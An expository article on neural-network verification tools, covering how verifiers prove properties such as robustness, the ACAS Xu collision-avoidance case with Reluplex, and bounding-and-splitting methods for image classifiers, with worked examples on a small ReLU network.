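# Neural-network verification tools and the evidence they give for the safety of a component

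## What a verifier checks and how its result becomes evidence

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a stated property, and tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in a given region or to find an input that breaks it. Researchers build verifiers for uses where a wrong output could do harm and testing can cover only a small part of the possible inputs, such as avoiding collisions between aircraft, recognizing road signs and monitoring aircraft parts. Since 2020, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared these tools on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools and 3,618 problems for the latest edition.

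A proof about a neural network is much narrower than a proof that an aircraft or car is safe. Showing that the vehicle is safe takes further steps, and a verifier provides evidence for only some of them.

### The network and its properties

Training sets a network's weights. After that, unless someone retrains it, the network is a fixed function f that turns a list of m numbers into a list of n numbers. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform aviation regulators, calls such a network a static model and limits its advice to static models. It defines a component as the trained network together with its fixed pre-processing (such as rescaling a sensor reading) and post-processing (such as picking the class with the highest score), but without the system that uses the component.

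A property has the form

for every input x in region X, the output f(x) lies in set Y.

In programming terms, X is a precondition and Y is a postcondition. Both are mostly linear constraints, such as a minimum and maximum value for each input (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*).

The most common property is local robustness, which requires a classifier to keep its answer when the input changes a little:

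for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x) = argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x₀).

Here x₀ is a given input, argmaxᵢ picks the class i with the highest score, the double bars denote a norm, which measures distance, and ε is the perturbation radius. Under the maximum norm, every pixel of an image may change by up to ε independently of the others. One image benchmark of 2026 uses ε = 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, put the property in the general form by subtracting each other class's score from the score of x₀'s class and requiring all these margins to be at least zero. Cordeiro and colleagues use the same word to mean that the outputs move by no more than a small amount δ, and a classifier can satisfy either definition while failing the other.

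Regulators in credit scoring and insurance pricing require monotonicity, which means that a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. Formally, if x and x′ differ only in the risk factor, and that factor is higher in x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′). *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking this on an arbitrary trained network is as hard as checking robustness. Because the property compares the outputs for two inputs, the verifier has to check two copies of f together. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the file format in which most tools read properties, could describe only one network. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), users worked around this by merging networks into one file before the proof, so they verified a different file from the one that ran in the product.

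An output-range property directly limits a network's output. For example, some databases use a network to predict a record's position from its search key. The VNN-COMP problems for these networks specify an interval of keys and an interval of positions, and the network's prediction for every key in the first interval must fall within the second.

A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example:

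f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x + 0.5) + 0.6, for x from −1 to 1.

ReLU is the activation function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The property to check is "f(x) is above 0". The three ReLU terms switch on or off at x = −0.5 and x = 0, so the function has three straight pieces. The output falls from 1.6 to 1.1 between x = −1 and x = −0.5, then falls to 0.1 at x = 0 and stays there up to x = 1. Its lowest value is 0.1, so the property holds with a margin of 0.1. Checking each piece works with three ReLUs, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly as ReLUs are added. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) recall in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the exact decision problem is NP-complete for the most popular architectures and properties, which means no known method avoids very long run times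 in the worst case.

### Three verdicts and two qualities

A verifier returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". "Holds" reports a proof for the whole region. "Violated" should come with a counterexample, a concrete input in X whose output lies outside Y. Everything else is "unknown", including, for practical purposes, a run that crashed or hit its time limit. Raw tool output often uses "unsat" for "holds" and "sat" for "violated". These words are easy to misread because a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, not the wanted behaviour, so "unsat" means that no counterexample exists.

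A verifier is sound if every "holds" it returns is true, and complete if, given enough time, it returns "holds" whenever the property is true. If a verifier is unsound, a safety argument can rest on a false proof, and the reader cannot tell this from the output. An incomplete verifier can return "unknown" for a true property, which leaves a gap in the argument even though the network has no fault.

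The running example shows the second problem. Suppose a tool bounds each ReLU term separately, with the first two at least 0 and the third at most 1.5. It can then guarantee only that f(x) is at least −0.9. This does not settle the property, so the tool has to return "unknown". *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes this as a "don't know" state, in which the bounds are too loose to prove something true.

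Completeness is worth little without soundness. Szász and colleagues point out that a program that only searches for counterexamples, and returns "holds" when it finds none, counts as complete because it always returns "holds" for a true property. It is not sound, because it can miss a counterexample that exists. The 2026 entrant SobolBox is close to this design. It samples inputs, refines the most extreme ones, and returns "unsat" if no violation is possible within the range of outputs it has found. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound".

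Both words describe an algorithm under ideal conditions, and the software that implements it can fail to meet that description. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner, returned at least one incorrect result or reported "violated" without a counterexample. The winner did so once.

### A thousand samples and one narrow dip

Suppose a tester evaluates the running example at a thousand evenly spaced points and finds every output at 0.1 or higher. Now take a second network with three more ReLU units:

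g(x) = f(x) − 400 · [ReLU(x + 0.0005) − 2 · ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.0005)].

The bracket is zero except between −0.0005 and 0.0005, where it dips, and g(0) = −0.1. The thousand points are about 0.002 apart, and the two nearest to zero are at about −0.001 and 0.001. The test therefore gives identical results for both networks, although the property is true of f and false of g. A thousand random points would also all miss the inputs with a negative output about 78% of the time, because those inputs fill only about 1/4,000 of the interval.

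Even the most accurate real networks have weak spots of this sort without anyone planting them. As Cordeiro and colleagues recall, changes to an image's pixels that are too small for a person to see can flip a classifier's answer. Better search methods find many such inputs, but not all. SoundnessBench, a set of VNN-COMP problems, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the standard attack, which follows the network's gradient towards a wrong answer. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) treats testing and simulation as crucial to safety work but says they cannot give a formal guarantee. This distinction seems right, because a thousand passing samples are evidence about how often the network fails, while a sound "holds" result is evidence that it never fails in the region.

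### Claims about the component and claims about the system

Safety engineers collect such results in an assurance case. The standard for Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing these cases as diagrams, defines an assurance case as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system will work as intended in a defined use and environment (quoted in *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains*, 2025). The claim is the statement to be shown, the evidence is artefacts such as test results or proofs, and the argument is the set of reasons why the evidence supports the claim.

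Suppose the running example is part of a heating plant's controller. Pre-processing turns a temperature t between 0 and 200 °C into x = (t − 100)/100, and any output above 0 opens a cooling valve. The claim about the component is that it commands the valve to open for every reading from 0 to 200 °C. A "holds" result for f on the interval from −1 to 1 is good evidence for this claim because the rescaling maps 0–200 °C exactly onto that interval, the verifier is sound, and the network it checked is the one in the controller.

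"The plant never overheats" is a claim about the system. It depends on several things the verdict does not cover: the sensor must read correctly, the valve must respond correctly to commands, a command of 0.1 must provide enough cooling, and there must be some provision for a reading outside the region, such as 210 °C.

Cordeiro and colleagues write the same division as three statements to prove. First, the network f has the network property. Second, combining any network that has this property with the pre- and post-processing gives a component with the desired component property. Third, any component with the component property makes the whole program behave as required. Verifiers deal with only the first statement. Because the other two apply to any network or component with the relevant property, a team that retrains f can keep their proofs and repeat only the first.

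The second statement is harder than it looks. A yes/no input usually reaches the network as 0 or 1, but verifiers often check the whole range from 0 to 1, because treating the two values as separate cases requires much more computation. A counterexample at 0.97 then violates the network property but doesn't correspond to any input the component could receive. A result of "holds" for the whole range still covers 0 and 1.

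The safety argument must also address how much of the component's operational design domain the proofs cover. Agogino and colleagues use this term for the conditions for which a component's behaviour is designed, as its requirements describe them. Robustness proofs around 200 test images cover 200 small neighbourhoods in that domain but do not establish how the network behaves between them. Agogino and colleagues list the kinds of evidence that certification needs but do not address how much is enough for a given level of risk.

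### What a result must record

A verdict on its own cannot support an argument, because nobody else can tell what it is a verdict about. A usable record has at least these entries:

- The exact network file, with a checksum and the version of its format. Most verifiers read ONNX, an exchange format whose meaning has no formal definition and shifts between versions. Roy and colleagues ask for the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions with every verification task and observe that current practice sometimes omits them.
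- The property, both in plain words and in the file that the tool read. Under VNN-LIB 1.0 different tools accepted incompatible variants of the language. The files are also hard to review by eye: for one small image classifier, the single line that defines robustness becomes a couple of thousand lines.
- The region, in the units of the network and in those of the sensor, with a note on how it relates to the operational design domain.
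- The arithmetic of the proof and that of the deployed network, which is the network as it runs on its actual hardware and software. Manino and colleagues give a small example of why this matters. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit floating point it drops slightly between 15 and the next few representable numbers.
- The version of the tool, its settings, the time limit and the hardware. A last-minute bug in Agate, a new tool in 2026, produced invalid counterexamples and contributed to a count of 955 incorrect or unsupported results; its developer has since fixed the bug, so a verdict from "Agate" means little without the version. Hardware can matter just as much. The developers of PyRAT, a French verifier, state that it stays sound under floating-point rounding on an ordinary processor, and do not extend that statement to graphics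 processors.
- The verdict, with the counterexample if there is one.
- The instances left undecided, by number and by name. An instance is one property, one network and one time limit.

The number of undecided cases can change a conclusion. Ladner and colleagues give results for two image classifiers, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The smaller network has the higher certified accuracy (the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the tool proves robust), at 66.04% against 60.28%. But the tool ran out of time on 6.58% of the images for the smaller network and 14.33% for the larger. If every undecided image were robust, the larger network would lead by 74.61% to 72.62%.

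The two decided verdicts also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone with the network can run it on a counterexample, but a "holds" verdict gives no single input to try. In 2026 the VNN-COMP organisers ran counterexamples with fixed software versions, and let one overturn another tool's "holds" only if it met the property file exactly, with no allowance for rounding. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had relied on the same asymmetry a year earlier by placing the burden of proof on the tool that reported a violation when tools disagreed. Trust in a "holds" verdict therefore depends on trust in the tool, unless the tool also writes out a proof for a small separate program to check. Some verifiers can now do this, and the organisers hope to require it eventually.

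### The families of tools

Tools often combine several methods. In its 2026 runs, NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first searched for counterexamples, then computed rough enclosures of the possible outputs, then finer ones, and finally exact sets. It also has a probabilistic mode for large networks. The record has to name the method as well as the tool because the methods give different kinds of answer.

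| Family | Method in brief | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solvers | Turn network and property into one set of logical or numerical constraints | "Holds" or "violated" if time allows, otherwise "unknown" |
| Bounding and splitting | Compute guaranteed limits on the output and divide the problem where they are too loose | "Holds" when the limits suffice, "violated" when a counterexample turns up, "unknown" when splitting stops early |
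| Reachable sets | Compute all possible outputs for the region, or a set that encloses them | The output set itself, and "holds" if it lies inside Y; an enclosure that spills over leaves "unknown" |
| Probabilistic methods | Draw random inputs and apply statistics | A claim that holds with a stated probability, not for every input |
| Search for counterexamples | Look for the worst input by sampling or optimisation | "Violated" with a counterexample, or "unknown" if nothing turns up |

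## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks and exact solvers

The standard test case for exact solvers comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, designed to succeed TCAS, the warning system that all large commercial aircraft must carry. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, ACAS Xu advises its own aircraft (the ownship) to turn left, turn right or keep its course.

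### Why a table became 45 networks

ACAS Xu's designers computed its advice in advance. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities, and used dynamic programming to score every action in every situation. The resulting table fills hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) starts from a version 180 times smaller, with five scores for each of 120 million situations. Even that version takes more than 2 GB, too much for older certified avionics, which would need something below about 120 MB. Memory is still an obstacle. The latest variants of one flight management computer have 512 MB, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

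Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the table. Their first network took up only 2.4 MB, but it took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup, and ACAS Xu may have to handle 30 intruders in the one second between advisories. They therefore divided the table by two of its seven variables, the previous advisory (five values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). They trained a small network for each of the 45 combinations. Only one network has to run in a given situation, which made the networks slightly faster than the table.

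Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, as an angle from the ownship's heading
- ψ, the intruder's own heading relative to the ownship's
- v_own, the ownship's speed in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed in feet per second.

Both angles are in radians and run from −π to π. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified a set of these networks with 300 ReLUs each. In that set, the lowest score marks the best action.

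In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks of Julian and colleagues led to slightly fewer near mid-air collisions than the table (1.45 against 1.47 per 10,000 encounters), but they reversed the direction of a turn more often. In the same paper, the researchers name Reluplex as a way to get the guarantee that simulation cannot give.

### One linear problem for each on/off pattern

An exact solver uses the fact that a ReLU is either active (input at least 0) or inactive (input at most 0). Once each ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a linear function, and the question of whether some input in X has an output outside Y becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities. Linear programming, a standard and fast method, can determine whether they have a solution.

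The running example is f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x + 0.5) + 0.6 for x from −1 to 1, and the property is that f(x) stays above 0. Three ReLUs give 2³ = 8 on/off patterns. Three patterns cover a stretch of the interval:

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | ReLU(x + 0.5) | Inputs that fit | f(x) on them | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | on | off | −1 to −0.5 | 0.6 − x | 1.1 |
| off | on | on | −0.5 to 0 | 0.1 − 2x | 0.1 |
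| on | off | on | 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Two of the remaining patterns fit only the point x = 0, where f is again 0.1. The last three are impossible because they require x to be both at least 0 and at most −0.5. No pattern allows f(x) ≤ 0, so the verdict is "holds", and the exact minimum is 0.1. Bounding each term separately gave a lower bound of only −0.9 because it ignores that all three terms depend on the same x.

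With 300 ReLUs there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, too many to list. A practical solver therefore postpones the choices and works out what each one implies before making another. In the running example, choosing the mode of ReLU(x) is enough, so the solver examines two cases instead of eight. If ReLU(x) is active, then x ≥ 0, so −x ≤ 0 and x + 0.5 ≥ 0.5. This fixes the other two ReLUs and gives f(x) = 0.1. If ReLU(x) is inactive, then x ≤ 0, so ReLU(−x) is active and at least 0, while ReLU(x + 0.5) is at most 0.5. Therefore f(x) ≥ 0 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, whichever mode the third ReLU is in.

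### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex, whose name joins "ReLU" and "simplex", builds this postponement into the simplex method for linear problems. Simplex keeps a list of equations and, for each variable, a lower limit, an upper limit and a current value. When a value is outside its limits, simplex moves it back and adjusts the variables that depend on it, rewriting the equations where necessary so that a different variable can move. It stops when every value is within its limits, or when a value is outside them and no other variable has room to change in a way that would correct it. In the second case, the problem has no solution.

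Reluplex adds a pair of variables for each ReLU, one for its input and one for its output, and lets the two disagree for a while. Katz and colleagues show this on a tiny network that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1:

1. All values start at 0. The output y is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The equation for y no longer balances, so Reluplex raises the output of the first ReLU to 0.5.
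3. The input of that ReLU is still 0, which does not match its output. Reluplex raises the input to 0.5.
4. This input must equal x, so x becomes 0.5. The input of the second ReLU becomes −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0.

Everything now fits, and x = 0.5 is a solution. Reluplex never had to decide in advance which ReLU was active.

When Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU's input-output pair five times, it splits the problem into one case where that ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. It also tightens the bounds on all variables during the search, which often determines whether other ReLUs are active or inactive without splitting on them. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. When a case ends in a contradiction, Reluplex traces the contradiction to the split that caused it. If that is the fifth of eight nested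 splits, Reluplex can abandon the three later ones immediately.

Katz and colleagues prove that this procedure is sound and complete, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Their program uses double-precision numbers because exact fractions would make it at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 rewriting steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues say these checks raise confidence in the results but don't guarantee soundness. A separately checkable proof would provide that guarantee.

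Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), its first version reimplemented the Reluplex procedure from scratch, with limited support for reasoning about the network as a whole and its own linear programming engine in place of the modified open-source one that Reluplex had used. Researchers have since used Marabou in a wide range of verification studies.

### Why no exact solver is fast on every network

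Katz and colleagues also prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints and produces an output that meets others. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it. To show that finding one is hard, they translate 3-SAT, a classic hard problem, into networks.

A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to make all of them true at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute this clause as

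1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r))),

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. A final neuron adds up the n clauses, and its output reaches n only if every clause is true. A method that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and nobody knows such a method.

The construction must also stop the inputs from taking values between 0 and 1. The formula that Katz and colleagues print still allows 0.5, but the proof is easy to repair. For each input p, the network can output p − ReLU(2p − 1), and the property can require this output to be 0. On the interval [0, 1], it is 0 only when p is 0 or 1.

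General-purpose solvers face the same difficulty. A mixed-integer program is a linear problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and it can express a ReLU with input z and output y through a switch b that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, |z − y| ≤ M(1 − b), y ≤ M·b, z ≤ M·b.

Here M is a constant larger than any value that can occur. With b = 1 the constraints force y = z, and with b = 0 they force y = 0 and z ≤ 0. The solver usually begins by letting b take any value from 0 to 1. At b = 0.5, y can be almost anything up to M/2, so a very large M makes this first estimate nearly useless, and the solver has to split the problem into the cases b = 0 and b = 1.

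Katz and colleagues gave eight simple questions about two ACAS Xu networks to Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, and to four general logic solvers, with four hours for each question. Gurobi answered three questions in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. Its logs showed that the three it answered quickly were the ones that did not require it to split. Two of the logic solvers answered two questions each and the other two answered none, while Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the 2025 competition winner, still uses the mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks, but first computes tight limits for each neuron.

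### Ten properties and their verdicts

The main experiment in Katz and colleagues concerns ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Three of them read in full:

- **Property 1.** If ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500. The angles can take any value. In words, a distant and much slower intruder must not make "clear of conflict" look very bad.
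- **Property 3.** If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. The intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the ownship, so the network must advise some turn.
- **Property 8.** If 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1 and both speeds are between 600 and 1,200, the lowest score belongs to "clear of conflict" or weak left. This property applies only to the network for a previous advisory of weak left and 100 seconds until the loss of vertical separation.

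The table gives the verdicts for all ten, with the total computing time for the cases that Reluplex decided.

| Property | Networks | Holds | Violated | Timed out | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same region: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: some turn | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
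| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: some turn | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5. Near intruder from the left: strong right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
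| 9. Near intruder after weak right: strong left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Of 171 cases, 130 hold, 36 are violated and 5 ran out of time. The decided cases took about ten days of computing altogether.

The violation of property 8 was a real fault, as Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already shown a similar discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed for 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

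The size of the region strongly affects the solving time. Katz and colleagues tested local robustness around five inputs of one network, and for one of these inputs the proof took 6 seconds at a perturbation radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. Property 7, which Reluplex could not decide, has the widest region, covering every angle, distances up to 60,760 feet and nearly every speed up to 1,200 feet per second.

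### The same benchmark eight years later

VNN-COMP still uses these networks. Its benchmark checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, which brings the total to 186 instances, and allows 116 seconds for each. In the 2025 results of Kaulen and colleagues, three tools (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum) decided every instance, finding that the property holds in 139 and is violated in 47. The five cases that Reluplex left open therefore now have answers.

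Times per property are harder to compare, because the published list does not label its instances by property. Its first 45 entries all have the verdict "holds", which fits property 1 on the 45 networks. If these are the property 1 instances, α,β-CROWN took 8 to 9 seconds on each, including 6 seconds of start-up time, while Reluplex had taken almost three hours on average for the 41 networks it could decide. nnenum took between one and four seconds on most of these entries and about a minute on two. Hardware accounts for part of the gain, since α,β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor and nnenum on a machine with 64 virtual processors. The benchmark is not easy for every tool, as NNV decided only 59% of the instances.

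Marabou is not among the seven tools ranked in 2025. Of those seven, NeuralSAT, which came second overall, is the closest to Reluplex in design. Like Reluplex, it combines a logic engine, which chooses on/off cases and learns from contradictions, with a second engine that tests whether each case is possible. NeuralSAT's second engine computes approximate limits instead of relying on simplex alone.

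### What the proofs establish about the networks

For property 3, the strongest claim about the networks alone is that none of the 42 gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score for any real-valued input in the stated region, including all the points between the table's entries. If Reluplex were the only evidence, this claim would be subject to the reservation about rounding. Three later tools that use different methods reached the same overall count of verdicts, so a solver error is a much less likely explanation for the result.

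The properties nevertheless cover only a small part of the networks' behaviour. If property 7's ranges are taken as the whole input space, property 1 covers about one five-thousandth of it and property 3 about one forty-millionth. Volume is a crude measure because some encounters matter far more than others, but the properties also leave out encounters that could be dangerous. Property 4 requires ψ to be exactly 0, so it excludes an intruder whose heading differs by a thousandth of a radian. Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network, and a proof about one network does not apply to the other 44.

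Some of the properties are also weak. Property 3 requires a turn in either direction, so a network that always turned towards the intruder would satisfy it. At the speeds it specifies, the two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more and meet within a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by less than 25 feet. Proving that the network advises a turn here is a reasonable check for gross errors, but it gives little reason to expect that the aircraft will miss each other. Whether they do depends on earlier advice and on how both aircraft move, which a verifier has to model separately.

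The step from the network to the component can also break a property. Because sensors are imperfect, ACAS Xu does not evaluate a single state of the encounter. As Julian and colleagues describe, it evaluates several possible states, weights their scores and picks the action with the best total. Suppose two equally likely states both lie in property 3's region, with these scores:

| Action | First state | Second state | Average |
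|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weak left | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Weak right | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Strong left or right | 10 | 10 | 10 |

"Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score in either state, so property 3 holds for both. But "clear of conflict" does have the lowest average score, so ACAS Xu would advise no turn. This cannot happen with property 5, because if strong right has the lowest score in every possible state, it also has the lowest average. Whoever writes the properties therefore needs to know how the rest of the component uses the scores.

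Someone must also argue that these ten properties are the right ones. Katz and colleagues chose them to show that the networks give no unnecessary turning advice, that regions with the same advice contain no stray exceptions, and that the networks do not advise strong turns when vertical separation will last. These aims are sensible, but the paper does not derive them from a list of the ways in which ACAS Xu could cause a collision. The outcome of property 2 shows why the derivation matters. When a property fails and the developers then decide that the network was right, the assurance case must record why, because the same decision could excuse a dangerous fault. Agreement with the whole lookup table would be a more demanding standard than any short list of properties. Christensen and colleagues note that Reluplex established selected properties but not this agreement, which they pursue by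 keeping a small lookup table beside the network.

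## Image classifiers and proofs by bounding and splitting

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, whereas a classifier for CIFAR-10 has 3,072, one for each colour value in an image of 32 × 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. The usual verification task is to determine whether changing each value in one photograph by up to 1/255 or 2/255 can alter the label. At 2/255, each value can take five brightness levels, so the region around a typical photograph contains about 5³⁰⁷² digital images, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

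Most tools for this task compute guaranteed bounds on the outputs and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. For CIFAR-10, the tool needs a lower bound above 0 on each of the nine margins between the correct class's score and the other classes' scores. The running example has a single output, which can represent one such margin.

### From interval bounds to linear bounds

The example is f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x + 0.5) + 0.6 for x from −1 to 1, and the property is that f(x) stays above 0. Interval bound propagation tracks only a minimum and a maximum at each step. Applied term by term, it gives f(x) ≥ 0 + 0 − 1.5 + 0.6 = −0.9. The 1.5 is the maximum of the third ReLU, whose input x + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5.

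Linear bounds keep track of x. Suppose the input z of a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. Two straight lines then enclose the ReLU:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range, which are 0 at l and u at u. The third term of f has a minus sign, so a lower bound on f needs its upper line. With l = −0.5 and u = 1.5,

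ReLU(x + 0.5) ≤ 1.5 · (x + 0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75x + 0.75.

The first two terms need lower lines, ReLU(x) ≥ α₁x and ReLU(−x) ≥ −α₂x. Adding everything up gives

f(x) ≥ α₁x − α₂x − (0.75x + 0.75) + 0.6 = (α₁ − α₂ − 0.75)x − 0.15.

With α₁ = 0.75 and α₂ = 0, x drops out and f(x) ≥ −0.15.

The bound depends heavily on the slopes. If α₁ and α₂ are equal, the bound is −0.75x − 0.15, which falls to −0.9 at x = 1 and is no better than the interval result. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019), two early methods of this kind, use a fixed rule that sets the slope to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 if it is smaller. Here u and −l are equal for both terms, so a rule that treats ties alike gives both terms the same slope and a lower bound of −0.9.

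α-CROWN (2021) adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, which means moving each slope in the direction that raises the bound. Starting from 0.5 for both and moving each by 0.125 at a time, it would go from −0.9 to −0.65, −0.4 and −0.15. The tool can stop after any step, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line.

No choice of slopes can raise the lower bound above −0.15. At x = 0, both lower lines are 0, and the upper line for the third ReLU is 0.75, while the ReLU's actual output is 0.5. This gap of 0.25 puts the bound at −0.15 when the true value is 0.1.

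In a network with many layers, the tool starts at the output and replaces one layer after another with such lines, until the bound is a linear function a·x + c of the pixels. Its lowest value over all images within ε of the photograph x₀ is

a·x₀ − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a₃₀₇₂|) + c,

because the worst change moves every pixel by the full ε against the sign of its coefficient. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, use this step at every hidden layer as well as at the output, since the lines for one layer depend on the limits of the neurons before it.

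### Splitting the problem

A bound of −0.15 leaves the property undecided. Branch and bound therefore splits the region, here at x = 0, and computes a new bound for each half.

For x from −1 to 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is −x. The third ReLU's input now runs only from −0.5 to 0.5, so its upper line is 0.5(x + 0.5 + 0.5)/1 = 0.5x + 0.5. This gives

f(x) ≥ 0 − x − (0.5x + 0.5) + 0.6 = −1.5x + 0.1 ≥ 0.1.

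For x from 0 to 1, all three ReLUs are fixed and f(x) is exactly 0.1, as in the exact solver's case analysis.

Both halves stay at 0.1 or above, so the verdict is "holds". If either half had remained below 0, the tool would have kept splitting it until it found a counterexample, finished the proof or ran out of time.

Halving the range of one pixel among 3,072 achieves very little, so image verifiers usually split on a ReLU instead, as Reluplex does. In the running example, x ≤ 0 when ReLU(x) is inactive. β-CROWN (2021) builds this constraint into the bound without a separate solver. With α₂ = 0, the bound in this case is −0.75x − 0.15, which drops to −0.9 if the tool still minimises over the whole interval up to x = 1. β-CROWN adds βx for some β ≥ 0. This term is never positive when x ≤ 0, so the sum is still a valid lower bound. Setting β = 0.75 cancels the x term and raises the bound to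 −0.15.

The result is still not 0.1, because the third ReLU's upper line uses the old limits of −0.5 and 1.5. Zhou and colleagues explain that existing programs usually compute the limits of hidden neurons only once at the start, because a large network has far too many neurons to repeat this for every subproblem. In the running example, the other half also stays at −0.15 with the old limits, so the tool would have to split both halves again on the third ReLU.

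Splitting in a different order can avoid this. If the tool splits the third ReLU first, the active case has the bound (α₁ − α₂ − 1)x + 0.1, which is 0.1 for α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0. The inactive case has the bound (α₁ − α₂)x + 0.6, which is 0.6 for equal slopes. Two cases are then enough, even with the old limits. Real tools estimate which neuron loosens the bound most and split that one first.

### Clipping and cutting planes

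Clip-and-Verify updates the old limits with little computation, using linear constraints the tool already has. The constraint x ≤ 0 shrinks the interval to [−1, 0], and the third ReLU's limits become −0.5 and 0.5. This restores the bound of 0.1.

The bounds on the output are useful in the same way. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the first linear bound is 0.25x − 0.15, which is positive for x above 0.6. With both slopes at 0, the bound is −0.75x − 0.15, which is positive for x below −0.2. Only the range from −0.2 to 0.6 still needs checking. There x + 0.5 runs from 0.3 to 1.1, so the third ReLU is always active. The bound is then 0.1, so clipping proves the property without a split.

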